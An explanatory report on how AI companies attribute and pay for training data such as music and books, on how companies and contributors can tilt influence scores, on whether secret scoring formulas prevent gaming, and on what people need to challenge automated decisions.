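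Suppose an answer about a bridge closure makes two points, each worth half the total. For the first point, Ana's article gets a support rating of 0.9, Ben's 0.6 and Chloe's 0. Ana and Ben both provide the first 0.6 of support, so they split it and get 0.3 each. Only Ana provides the remaining 0.3, which brings her to 0.6. For the second point, Chloe's article gets 1 and the others get 0. Since each point is worth half the total, Ana's share of the answer is 0.3, Ben's 0.15 and Chloe's 0.5.

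To test MaxShapley, two people marked the relevant sources for 295 questions, with six candidate sources for each. On one set of 100 questions, the overlap between MaxShapley's top sources and the marked ones was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. MaxShapley used about 5% of the computing needed for the full Shapley calculation. The results were weaker on a set of real web passages, some of which confused even the human readers.

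But MaxShapley compares the articles only with the finished answer, so it measures how well they support the answer, not how much they influenced it. If the model learned a fact in training and would have stated it anyway, an article that repeats the fact still gets the credit, and the authors whose work taught the model that fact get nothing.

Another approach uses the *core*, an idea from game theory. A division of money is in the core if no group gets less than it could have earned by itself, so no group would gain by leaving. In the example of Ana's and Ben's songs, Ana must get at least $6 and Ben at least $2, so any split of the $10 that gives Ana between $6 and $8 qualifies. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) selects the most equal of the qualifying splits, which here is $6 for Ana and $4 for Ben. If no division satisfies every group, it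 selects one that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible.

They prefer the core to the Shapley value because it gives no group a reason to leave. But the core can give replaceable people nothing. Suppose a $10 answer needs Ana's investigation and some background that either Ben or Chloe could supply. The Shapley value gives Ana $6.67 and the others $1.67 each. The core gives Ana all $10, because she and Ben could have earned the $10 without Chloe, and she and Chloe could have earned it without Ben. Both methods use the same facts about the answer, so no measurement could show which one to use.

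Harris and colleagues tested their method on questions with 32 documents each. The version that chose groups of documents at random typically needed about 2,200 language model calls per question, compared with 8,192 for an older method. Other versions needed only 64 to 145 calls, but some gave no credit to as many as 47% of the documents that contained the whole answer. The older method gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant documents. Researchers can find and count these errors, but they can't do the same for the training data of a large commercial model.

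### What companies sell

In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs. The licence relies on Sureel, a start-up founded in 2022, to trace which songs influenced the generated music. Sureel's system creates what Warner Music Group calls "AI DNA" for each work by splitting it into components and tracing how AI models use them. This product description doesn't show how accurate the tracing is.

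Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* groups Sureel with Musical AI and Soundverse as companies that promise to track influence inside the model. LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide use a simpler rule, dividing money by each contributor's share of the training data.

On 10 June 2026 Warner Music Group announced an agreement to buy Sureel. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose the price and that Sureel will keep operating as an independent platform. The Taiwanese news report *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* (陳, 2026) notes that Sureel had long argued for independent third-party attribution. It also cites *Billboard* on researchers who doubt that anyone can determine one work's contribution when tens of millions were used in training.

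The purchase creates a conflict of interest because Warner owns record labels and a music publisher, whose catalogues could compete with other people's for money that its own subsidiary helps to divide. If Sureel's scores split a pool of $10 million and Warner's correct share was 30%, a software change that gave Warner 31% would bring it an extra $100,000. With scores as noisy as those in the 22-catalogue test, other musicians couldn't tell such a change from ordinary error. There is no evidence that Warner has done anything like this, and an honest engineer could introduce the same bias by testing the software mainly on Warner's music.

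The conflict already matters to musicians outside Warner. In July 2026 Sureel AI and the music distributor Symphonic Distribution announced a partnership that lets Symphonic's independent artists and labels, if they choose to take part, track the use of their work in AI-generated content and share in the revenue. STIM's members also include people whose songs compete with those in Warner's catalogue. A conflict like this one is a problem even if nobody tries to tilt the scores, though an operator who wanted to could do it in several ways.

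Similar schemes exist for text. The American company ProRata runs an AI search engine, Gist, and has promised publishers half of its revenue, divided according to their contributions to its answers. The technical book publisher O'Reilly has promised its authors royalties when its AI answers draw on their work. Patel and colleagues write that the payment rules of such services remain opaque and that there is no clear evidence that payment depends on how relevant a source was to the answer.

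There seem to be no published figures for what any musician or writer has been paid because of an influence score, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether attribution has led to significant payments or is still mainly a selling point for licences.

### The case for flat fees

A musician can check a flat fee against her contract and bank statement without access to the model, and a change of attribution software can't cut her pay. As long as attribution scores are as poor as in the music tests, she also gives up little by accepting a flat fee, because a royalty based on those scores would mostly add random variation to her income.

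Deng and colleagues object that one-off fees don't grow when the AI company does, so musicians miss out on the value their work keeps producing. Zhang and colleagues add that offering everyone the same contract drives away distinctive musicians first, because they usually earn more elsewhere. The model then loses the styles it can't reproduce from other people's music.

An AI company could meet the first objection without measuring influence. It could put a fixed percentage of its revenue into a pool and divide the pool equally among things people can count, such as licensed tracks. If it earned $1 million and paid out 20%, each of 10,000 tracks would get $20, and if its revenue doubled, each would get $40. An accountant could check the calculation. But a song that had shaped thousands of outputs would earn the same as one that had made no difference, and a musician could raise her pay by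 cutting one long track into five short ones.

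## Who can tilt AI attribution payments, and how far?

Both the company that trains a model and the people it pays can tilt attribution payments. In tests on small models, further training cut authors' share of the money by more than 60%, and contributors who altered their data raised their own share up to sixfold. Both can do this while the attribution software works correctly. Researchers have proposed rules that reward contributors for honesty, but these work better for measurements than for songs, and they don't restrain the company.

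### The company that pays

Keating and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested whether a company could lower its royalty bill without breaking the rules. They trained a small language model on the 20 most downloaded books from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts. They assumed that the company owned five of the books and had to pay authors for the other 15. An honest outsider scored the training examples, using genuine copies of the books and the model actually in use. For each generated character the outsider examined, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples received equal shares of the pay. The company kept any money credited to its own five books.

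The company couldn't see or query the scoring method. It only trained the model further, in two ways. *Fine-tuning* is extra training on chosen material, in this case the authors' books. *Unlearning* is training in reverse, in this case on the free books, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. The results are averages over five ways of choosing the free books:

| Further training | Authors' share of $1 (TRAK) | Authors' share of $1 (LoGra) | Next characters guessed correctly in authors' books | Passages a judge matched to the right book |
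| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning and mild unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Fine-tuning and stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

Another language model read each generated passage and named the book it sounded most like. By that test, the books' styles became easier to recognise, while the authors' pay fell. The worst-hit author's pay under TRAK fell from 13 cents to 1 cent. In a separate demonstration, a model trained only on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet* wrote about Luke and the Death Star. After the further training, George Lucas's share under TRAK dropped from 45 cents to 10 cents.

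This happens because these methods give weight to examples the model has learned poorly. An example's score depends partly on how strongly it pulls on the finished model, and an example the model already predicts well has little pull left. In the earlier toy model, songs at 100, 110 and 150 beats per minute set the model's number at 120, so the fastest song pulls with a strength of 30 and the slowest with 20. If the company trains the model further on the fastest song until the number reaches 140, that song's pull falls to 10 and the slowest song's rises to 40. The slowest song now has the stronger pull, even though the model's music has become more like the fastest song. Real scores also depend on the direction of the pull, but a few very strong pulls can dominate them.

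With the biggest cut in royalties, the share of characters the model guessed correctly in the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%. Few companies would damage a product that much to save on royalties. The judge's verdict is only mildly reassuring, because a clumsy imitation can still sound more like *Dracula* than like 19 other books. The mild version is better for the company. Compared with fine-tuning alone, it saved another 18 cents under TRAK and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

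Keating and colleagues say that both steps have ordinary technical justifications, so a company could deny that it meant to cut royalties. That denial is believable for fine-tuning, but it is harder to explain why a company would make its model forget books it can use for free.

The model had about 11 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a commercial one, and it learned only from English books. Nobody knows yet whether the effect is as large in big models, and the Dartmouth group plans to test ones with 8 to 30 billion adjustable numbers. The test favoured authors in one respect, because a real company sees its royalty bills and could learn which kinds of training reduce them.

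### The people it pays

Contributors can also exploit this weakness by supplying work that the model predicts poorly. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that retrains its model regularly and pays for the 100 most influential training examples for each test case. A dishonest contributor takes a genuine picture and asks the current model to classify it. He then makes small changes that lower the model's confidence in the right answer, and submits the altered picture for the next round of training. He doesn't need access to the training data or the attribution scores.

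In the most extreme case, a contributor who altered 100 pictures in a collection of 11,000 raised his share of the pay from 0.98% to 6.31%. With a pool of $1 million, he would get $63,100 instead of $9,800, and the other contributors would lose the difference. In the other image tests, his share grew to between 1.9 and 6 times its original size. In a small text model trained on Shakespeare and scored with TRAK, it rose from 0.35% to 0.92%. Random changes of the same size gained him little or nothing, so raising the share takes some skill, although the software to do it is freely available.

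Inflated scores are harder to spot when contributors never hand over their data. Hospitals, for example, can train a model jointly without sharing patient records. Each one trains the current model on its own patients' data and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) set up ten such participants with collections of pictures. They focused mainly on the lowest-scoring one, which had no pictures of some categories. When it generated artificial pictures of the missing categories and trained on those too, its share rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, and it moved from tenth place to second.

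Gao and colleagues report that this doesn't harm the jointly trained model. In that example accuracy rose slightly, from 76.8% to 77.6%, but it fell in six of their nine combinations of pictures and models, once by more than four points. A standard filter that discards unusual contributions caught the cheat in at most 2% of rounds, while picking a participant at random would have caught it in 10%.

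When a participant fills a gap in the data with a picture generator, extra pay rewards something that was available to everyone, because the organiser could have run the same generator itself. This weakens the argument that the participant deserves more for filling the gap.

Royalties based on influence could also change what music people write. A streaming royalty requires a person or a bot to play the song, but a training royalty requires only that the song affect a model, so a producer could upload thousands of odd tracks that no one ever hears. Since uploaders already send Deezer nearly 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, some would surely try. This is a forecast, because companies have hardly begun to pay by influence. An AI company can refuse music it doesn't want, but a filter strict enough to keep out deliberately strange tracks would probably reject some experimental music too.

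### Rules that make honesty pay

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that pays contributors for helping a model predict test data the contributors can't see. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual test data.

Suppose Ana asks ten listeners whether they like a song, and seven do. The hidden test is one more listener's answer, and the model simply uses whatever percentage Ana reports. If 70% is her best estimate, she can work out what each report would earn her on average:

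| Ana reports | Score if the listener likes the song | Score if not | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | ln 0.9 = −0.11 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | −0.76 |

A contributor who exaggerates usually gains a little, but she loses so much when she is wrong that she does better by telling the truth. Sim and colleagues then apply a Shapley-style average, so that a contributor whose data repeat other people's gets less. They prove that a contributor still earns the most on average by submitting honest data, as long as the others are honest too.

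The scheme needs a trusted organiser to keep the test data secret, and each contributor may submit only once, under one name. The proof covers Bayesian models, which calculate probabilities directly from stated assumptions, but not the neural networks that generate music.

If there are no test data, the organiser can compare contributors with each other. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses each person's data to guess a fact about everyone else's, and charges that person the square of the error. For example, the organiser might use Ana's songs to guess what share of the other contributors' songs are slower than 110 beats per minute. If the true share is 50% and her songs suggest 40%, she loses 0.1² = 0.01. If she has padded her catalogue with invented fast songs and it suggests 10%, she loses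 0.4² = 0.16. More genuine data improve the guess, so she also has a reason to contribute more. In trials with text and images, contributors who added material invented by AI models lost more than honest ones.

But a musician who really does write only fast songs would lose even more, 0.5² = 0.25. The method assumes that everyone's data come from the same source, like repeated measurements of one thing, so it treats unusual data as a sign of lying. If most contributors invented data in the same way, it would treat the honest ones as liars.

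Both proposals have a deeper problem with art. Ana's song can't be true or false the way her survey can, and she isn't lying if she writes a strange one. A hidden set of test songs would reward whatever the person choosing them considers typical or good, and musicians couldn't inspect that choice.

These rules also don't address the Dartmouth result, because they restrain contributors and assume the organiser is honest. An AI company that ran such a scheme itself would be the organiser. Keating and colleagues don't claim that every attribution-based payment scheme must fail, but they leave defences to future work.

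### Paying without an influence score

With a fixed fee, neither side has a score to tilt, but the fee doesn't grow with the company. Clinton and colleagues note that paying everyone the same makes honesty trivially easy but gives nobody a reason to contribute more.

Contributors can also agree to divide a pool by counting works, as Water & Music reports that LANDR does. If the Dartmouth company had split its dollar equally among the 20 books, the authors would have received 75 cents however it trained the model, close to the 72 cents that the influence scores gave them at the start. But more influential works earn no more under this rule, and people can add works to increase their share, so somebody has to decide which works may enter the pool.

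Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI (2025), in *Attribution-by-Design*, regard a song's influence through training as impossible to measure reliably. They instead propose a music generator whose users choose reference songs from a licensed catalogue, perhaps one for the guitar and another for the voice. The software checks that the artists allow this use, generates the new song from the references, and pays the artists. Because the user's choice is recorded, nobody has to estimate whom to pay.

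The record proves that a user picked Ana's song, but not how much it shaped the result. If the model learned how drums sound from Chloe's recordings, and users pick only songs by Ana and Ben, Chloe gets nothing from those users. Morreale and colleagues leave payment for training to licences. They also expect many users to type a description instead of choosing songs, and software to pick the references for them. Musicians' pay would then depend on a recommender, as it does on Spotify. A bot could also request the same song all day. Famous songs would probably do best, which would benefit Sony because it owns one of the three major labels.

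### Paying trusted contributors more

Another way to counter manipulated data is to give more weight to data from people with a good record. *ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) weights each piece of training data by multiplying four scores between 0 and 1, which reflect how well it agrees with other data, whether anyone has verified it, the contributor's reputation and how recent it is. The weights control how the model learns, and the paper suggests using them as a starting point for payment.

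The suggested values put newcomers at a disadvantage. Peer-reviewed data from an established contributor might get 0.85 for verification and 0.8 for reputation, which multiply to 0.68. A newcomer who vouches for her own data might get 0.25 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.10. If the data are otherwise equally good, the established contributor's count almost seven times as much. The newcomer may be just as honest, but with so little weight she will find that hard to prove.

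On five small datasets, Zahn and colleagues report 33–72% fewer errors than with a method based only on how well the data agree. But when the verification and reputation numbers were random noise, multiplying them in did up to 85% worse than that method, so they added a test that ignores the two numbers when they don't fit the data. Their weights also measure how good a contributor's data is, not how much it mattered to the model, so a reliable contributor of redundant work could be overpaid. A well-known musician can also alter her recordings as easily as an unknown one.

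### A correct calculation on a tilted model

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that it is easy to catch a company that reports false influence scores, at least in simple models. True scores follow a formula that produces a recognisable pattern, so an auditor who can submit test cases will notice invented ones, even without the training data.

They then calculated influence correctly but manipulated the model. Their imagined company works with one data supplier and wants that supplier's pictures at the top of the influence ranking, so it searches for a model that is about as accurate as the unmanipulated one but gives a chosen picture a higher score. With simple image classifiers, this moved a randomly chosen picture to first place in 64% to 88% of attempts, depending on the collection, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points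 of the unmanipulated model's. Some pictures can't be moved up whatever the company does. Nobody can detect the manipulation without access to the training process or its logs.

Recalculating the scores therefore can't reveal a distortion that entered earlier. In the Dartmouth test, an accountant who repeated every step with the genuine books and the model in use would confirm that the authors were due 26 cents. An accountant would also approve the altered pictures, because the model did give them high scores.

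The accountant would need the model from before fine-tuning to notice the Dartmouth company's manoeuvre. Scoring both versions would show the authors' share dropping from 72 cents to 26, and the company would have to explain why. A licence could go further and base payment on the earlier version, but then any musician whose work the company added during fine-tuning would earn nothing.

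## Does keeping the formula secret stop people from gaming it?

Secrecy protects a measure when faking a good score is easy and outsiders can't work out what counts. When people can partly guess the rule, secrecy can cause more wrong decisions than it prevents, and honest people with nobody to learn from tend to lose the most. Secrecy wouldn't have stopped the attacks on AI attribution, because neither the company that cut authors' pay nor the contributors who raised their own needed to see the scores.

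### The operators' case

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates Goodhart's law with an example about school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to choose pupils. If parents found out, they could fill an attic with books nobody reads. The school would lose a good predictor, and a bright child from a family that couldn't afford the books might lose a place. Once parents knew the rule, the school couldn't make it secret again.

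People have gamed rules after learning how they work. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research on Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that determined who qualified for a social programme. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. Britain's competition regulator partly accepted the argument that disclosure enables gaming, and let Google withhold information that could lead to manipulation.

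An operator can hide the weights in a formula more easily than the facts that go into it. In Indonesia, after census-takers added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning them by 16% in a later survey. They could guess from the question that owning a television might count against them, without seeing a formula.

### A bank that expects gaming

Hardt and colleagues model the problem, which they call *strategic classification*, as a two-move game. First the decision-maker commits to a rule and publishes it. Then people change their data if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The decision-maker wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything, so it should choose the rule that does this most accurately after they have reacted.

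Suppose loan applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more deserve a loan. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming a better borrower. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 50, everyone from 40 to 50 moves up to 50 and gets a loan, so the bank misjudges 10% of applicants. If the bank expects this and publishes a cutoff of 60 instead, exactly the applicants who deserve a loan can reach it, so it makes no errors.

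In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when the bank accounts for gaming but keeps its rule secret. They define the *price of opacity* as the rule's error rate when people act on a guess about it, minus its error rate when they know it.

Suppose the bar is 60 but people believe it is 58. Applicants from 48 to 58 raise their scores only to 58, and those between 58 and 60 do nothing because they think they have passed. The bank refuses all of them, including those from 50 to 60, who deserved loans. A belief that is wrong by 2% of the scale has produced a 10% error rate. Overestimating the bar does less harm. If people believe it is 62, those from 52 upwards aim for 62 and pass, and the only deserving applicants who give up are those from 50 to 52.

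| Bar | What people believe | Whom the bank misjudges | Errors | Price of opacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 60 (correct) | nobody | 0% | |
| 60 | 58 | refuses 50–60 | 10% | +10 points |
| 60 | 62 | refuses 50–52 | 2% | +2 points |
| 60 | no idea, so nobody changes anything | refuses 50–60 | 10% | +10 points |
| 50 | 50 (correct) | accepts 40–50 | 10% | |
| 50 | no idea, so nobody changes anything | nobody | 0% | −10 points |
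| 50 | half know, half have no idea | accepts half of 40–50 | 5% | −5 points |

If the bank sets the bar at 50 without allowing for gaming, it does better to hide it from everyone. The hidden bar of 50 is as accurate as the published bar of 60 and easier on applicants. Under the published bar, people whose true scores are between 50 and 60 have to inflate them, by 5 points on average, to get a loan they already deserve, and anyone too honest to do so is refused.

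The advantage lasts only while the bar stays secret. Once half the applicants know it, 5% of decisions are wrong. The bank can't fix this by quietly moving the bar to 60, because applicants who score 55 and still believe the bar is 50 would see no reason to raise their scores, and the bank would refuse them.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a rule makes decisions worse whenever it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudged. When a bank hides its rule, everyone whose result changes goes from acceptance to refusal, because people who know the rule always do at least as well as people who guess. Some of these refusals correct mistakes made under the published rule, but there can't be more corrections than mistakes. Suppose a published rule misjudges 3% of applicants, and hiding it changes the result for 10% from acceptance to refusal. At most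 3 of those 10 points are corrections, so at least 7 are new errors, and the error rate rises by at least 4 points.

### Learning from other people's refusals

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. They trained a rule that took gaming into account, using six facts such as card use and length of credit history. They then simulated applicants who guessed the rule from some number of other people's applications and results.

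When applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule applied to unaltered data. When they had seen only a few examples, its error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than when they knew the rule. The gap was still about 4 points after each applicant had seen 4,096 examples, far more than anyone could collect from friends. With few examples, the simulated lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule.

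Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers also let each person learn from friends and friends of friends. One woman would have got her loan if she had left her application alone, but nearly everyone she could learn from had been refused, so she changed it and was refused too. Another was close enough to approval for a change to be worthwhile, but she knew few people, overestimated what it would take and didn't try. A third had good connections, correctly guessed that she would pass and left her application unchanged.

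The test used real people's records but simulated their behaviour. Its "right" answers were Prosper's own credit grades, so it can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The simulated lender also made the avoidable mistake of assuming that applicants knew the rule it was hiding from them. A lender that could predict their guesses could allow for them, but that would be hard in practice because applicants may have asked different people, such as a broker or a cousin.

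### A test with real money in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that judge them by how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app that paid people instead of lending to them. In some weeks it offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use looked like that of a high earner, and in others it rewarded people for looking intelligent or active. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the rule that set the payment and a calculator that showed what each call or text would earn.

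The researchers compared an ordinary rule with one designed to withstand gaming. To build the second, they paid people to change one habit at a time, for example 3 shillings for every text sent, and measured how much each habit changed. Texts were easy to fake and calls were harder, so in the rule for income they cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three-quarters and the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%.

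The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over the three kinds of offer. Payments themselves averaged about $3.

| | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Rule that allows for gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Secrecy protected the ordinary rule, which was 23% less accurate when people could see it. People who had to guess how high earners use their phones seem to have guessed badly. They made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what high earners do, although these changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

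The 2020 paper puts the loss from openness at 8%, comparing the ordinary rule kept hidden with the gaming-resistant rule made public. A later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports a loss of 9.3%. But the most accurate option in the table is the gaming-resistant rule kept hidden, and publishing that rule raised its error by 13%. So better design removed much, but not all, of the damage from publication.

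Phone habits explained only about 2% of the differences in income, so the income rule had little accuracy to lose. The experiment also lasted only about 16 weeks. Over several years, people might have shared tricks and learned a hidden rule just as well as a published one.

Publishing a rule also favours people who are good at faking. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to fake phone habits as someone at the 10th. Hiding the rule favours people with well-informed friends instead.

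Operators can use the Kenyan method to test their claim that publishing a formula would ruin the measure. They can pay a sample of users to change a long list of habits, including some that don't count, without revealing which ones do. From the results, they can calculate how much gaming would damage the measure if the formula were public. A company that has never run such a test is guessing how much secrecy protects its measure.

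### Rules that keep changing

Operators usually combine secrecy with regular updates. Suppose the bank starts with a bar of 50 and raises it by two points a year, and people discover each bar. The error rate falls from 10% to 8%, then 6%, and reaches zero only after five years. A lender also has to wait for borrowers to default before it knows that a rule has failed.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can't see the current rule and prepare for a weighted average of past ones. γ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how long they remember. If γ is 0.9, last year's rule counts in full, the one before it counts 90% as much, and so on.

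Suppose a college that has long admitted applicants on a maths test switches to an essay without announcing it, and some deserving applicants can submit either one but not both. With γ at 0.9, the essay rule takes seven years to outweigh the old one in people's memories. Until then, those applicants would send a maths test and be rejected, which an announcement would have prevented. Shao and colleagues prove that in some situations, hiding the rule multiplies a decision-maker's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10. The notice that Google must give British publishers before some changes should reduce such errors.

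Secrecy can also make it harder for a decision-maker to learn from its mistakes. An applicant who knows a lender's rule and can't meet it has no reason to alter her record, so a lender that wrongly refuses her still sees her real one. If she has to guess the rule, she may alter her record anyway. Three different people might then send in identical applications, and the lender can't tell which of them it misjudged. Shao and colleagues prove that this can multiply mistakes by up to the number of different people who can make themselves look the same.

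Both results describe the worst case. They assume that a perfect rule exists and that the decision-maker doesn't choose rules at random.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) models a decision-maker who picks a rule at random for each applicant, and finds that revealing the chosen rule can work better than hiding it. If applicants know only the odds when they respond, the decision-maker's mistakes can stay at a fixed multiple of those the best single rule would have made. The average gap between the decision-maker's error rate and the best single rule's shrinks towards zero if applicants see which rule was picked. Picking at random stops an opponent from choosing the applicants most likely to cause a mistake, and revealing the rule makes each applicant's response predictable.

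### After a rule gets out

Google's move to a secret search formula hasn't ended the trade in links that followed the publication of PageRank. Björkegren and colleagues note that companies still spend many millions of dollars a year manipulating their websites to rank higher. Secrecy may make that spending less effective, but measuring the difference would require Google's records of the spam it catches. Without those records, outsiders have learned little about gaming from the Google documents leaked in 2024.

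Keeping credit scores secret gave people a reason to investigate them. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a project in which Germans donated their credit data so that volunteers could try to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret score. SCHUFA has now published the rule for its new score, which is a much larger test of what happens when people know how they are scored.

It is too early to say whether Germans are gaming the formula. According to vzbv (2026), people complained that their ratings had dropped from excellent to good, acceptable or sufficient, although their finances had not changed. The complaints suggest that the formula changed, but they are weak evidence about gaming, because people who had inflated their scores would be unlikely to complain. Default rates will be better evidence. If people with 700 points in 2028 default more often than people with 700 points did in 2026, gaming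 is one likely reason, though a recession could have the same effect.

### Improving the score by improving the borrower

The bank example assumed that people raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. Suppose instead that they clear overdue debts and become reliable enough to match their new scores. If the bank publishes a bar of 50, everyone scoring from 40 to 50 improves and deserves the loan they get. The bank makes no errors and issues ten more good loans per hundred applicants. If it hides the bar, those ten people may never learn that a few months of repayments would have been enough to qualify.

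Hardt and colleagues' model leaves out this benefit because it compares every decision with what people deserved before they changed. A borrower who cleared her debts would count as having successfully gamed the rule. Björkegren and colleagues also leave such improvements out of their model. Research on strategic classification therefore tends to overstate the harm of publishing a rule that rewards people for getting better at what it measures.

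Link farms, groups of websites built to link to one another, don't help readers, so money spent on them is wasted. Holding several credit cards to look creditworthy is similarly wasteful. Many criteria can be met either by real improvement or by gaming. Ana, whose loan application failed partly because she had used 85% of her card limit, could lower that figure by paying off debt, or she could clear the card by borrowing from her brother, which would leave her total debt unchanged.

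A secret rule can also discourage sensible behaviour. According to PwC Legal, people could lose points under SCHUFA's old score for comparing offers from several lenders. A borrower who heard about this might have taken the first loan offered and paid more interest. The new score is meant to end that penalty.

Instead of hiding a criterion that is easy to fake, an operator can sometimes replace it with one that a cheat can't change without defeating the purpose of cheating. Hardt and colleagues tried this on fake reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a review that links to malicious software, but removing the link would make the review useless to the spammer. The researchers' rule took into account how much each change would hurt the spammer, and it was more accurate than a standard rule even when spammers did only a little gaming.

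### Announcing more than one rule

An operator can also reveal part of the formula. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an employer who tells applicants that the interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. Applicants who are good at both don't need to worry, but those who are good at only one have to learn the other or risk being tested on it. This makes it harder to get by on cramming.

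In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, the operator must include the real rule among those it announces, and a regulator limits how many it may list or how far apart they may be. On artificial data designed to show what ambiguity can do, the real rule was right 88.4% of the time when it was published alone, 94.5% when two rules were announced and 99.2% when three were. Some ambiguity can also help applicants. In a second simulation, the effort that qualified people needed to be sure of passing fell at first as the list grew, then rose again.

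The gains come from combining different criteria. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that a bank can't raise its best achievable accuracy by being vague about a single pass mark, for instance by saying it lies between 55 and 60. They also assume that people make an effort only if it guarantees success under every rule on the list. Many job applicants would instead prepare for one topic and hope it comes up, which would shrink the advantage.

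### Where secrecy is defensible

Keeping a fact secret makes sense when it is easy to fake, honest people don't need to know it, and the operator has no substitute that is harder to fake. The signals Spotify uses to detect fake plays probably meet these conditions, because knowing them would help bot operators but not honest musicians. This justifies hiding only the signals, so Spotify could still tell a musician how many of her plays it had rejected.

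Google's secrecy about clicks is harder to judge. Publishers who knew exactly how much clicks counted might write more misleading headlines, so Google has a reason to hide the weight. But many publishers already believed that clicks mattered while Google's staff were denying it, so the denials mostly misled those who believed them.

Credit bureaus have a weak case for hiding criteria such as late payments, because the obvious way to improve a score based on them is to pay on time. Bureaus also see who defaults, so they can detect gaming and give less weight to whatever people have learned to fake.

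An AI company that pays contributors according to their influence also has a weak case for keeping its formula secret, because contributors can find out what raises their scores by testing the model. Secrecy would stop them only if the company also hid the model, which is the product it sells.

Any of these defences can stop working. Once consultants sell a reliable account of a hidden rule, the people who most want to game it already know it, and the rule stays secret only from those who can't pay.

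## What must an explanation contain for someone to challenge the result?

A streaming service can tell a musician how many of her plays it rejected without revealing its fraud signals. To get those plays counted, she also needs to know which ones were rejected, what data the service relied on, what would prove they were real, and who can restore them. Most explanation software helps people get a better result next time rather than challenge the one they already have. Even good evidence won't help her if no law or contract entitles her to a correction. If the money comes from a shared pool, correcting her pay also lowers everybody else's.

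### Five places where a challenge can fail

Suppose Ana records lullabies. People leave them on repeat all night, which a fraud filter can easily mistake for bot activity. In one month the service counts 70,000 of her 100,000 plays and rejects the rest as fake. At a third of a cent per play, she loses $100.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways in which a challenge to such a decision can fail. Ana could run into any of them:

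| Failure | What happens to Ana | What she needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reason | Her statement lists 70,000 plays and leaves out the others | Notice that the service rejected 30,000 plays, and why |
| A reason without evidence | The service tells her it found artificial listening | The dates, countries and number of accounts behind those plays |
| Evidence without a forum | She can show that the plays look real, but the service deals only with her distributor | An appeal that she can bring herself |
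| A forum without standards | An appeals clerk hears her and can decide however he likes | Published rules on what proves that plays are real |
| Standards without a remedy | The clerk agrees with her, but the service has already paid out the month's money | A duty to pay her what she is owed |

"We rejected 30,000 plays because our system classified them as artificial" would be a true explanation, but it would solve only the problem in the top row, and Ana would still be $100 short.

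Stewart treats these as stages, each depending on the one before, but disputes don't always follow that order. In the Austrian credit case, CK went to court first, and the court's expert then worked out what evidence she needed. A rule about who has to prove what can also make up for missing evidence. An American borrower can get a false entry deleted without proving it false, because the credit bureau has to verify it. If the service had to restore every play it couldn't show was fake, Ana would need much less information, though bot operators would appeal too.

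### The record of 168 disputes

Stewart also collected 168 legal and regulatory disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and policing, and recorded how much evidence the challengers had about each system. Full access meant the input data, the results, and either the system's logic or comparable cases, while partial access meant only results or overall patterns.

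| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
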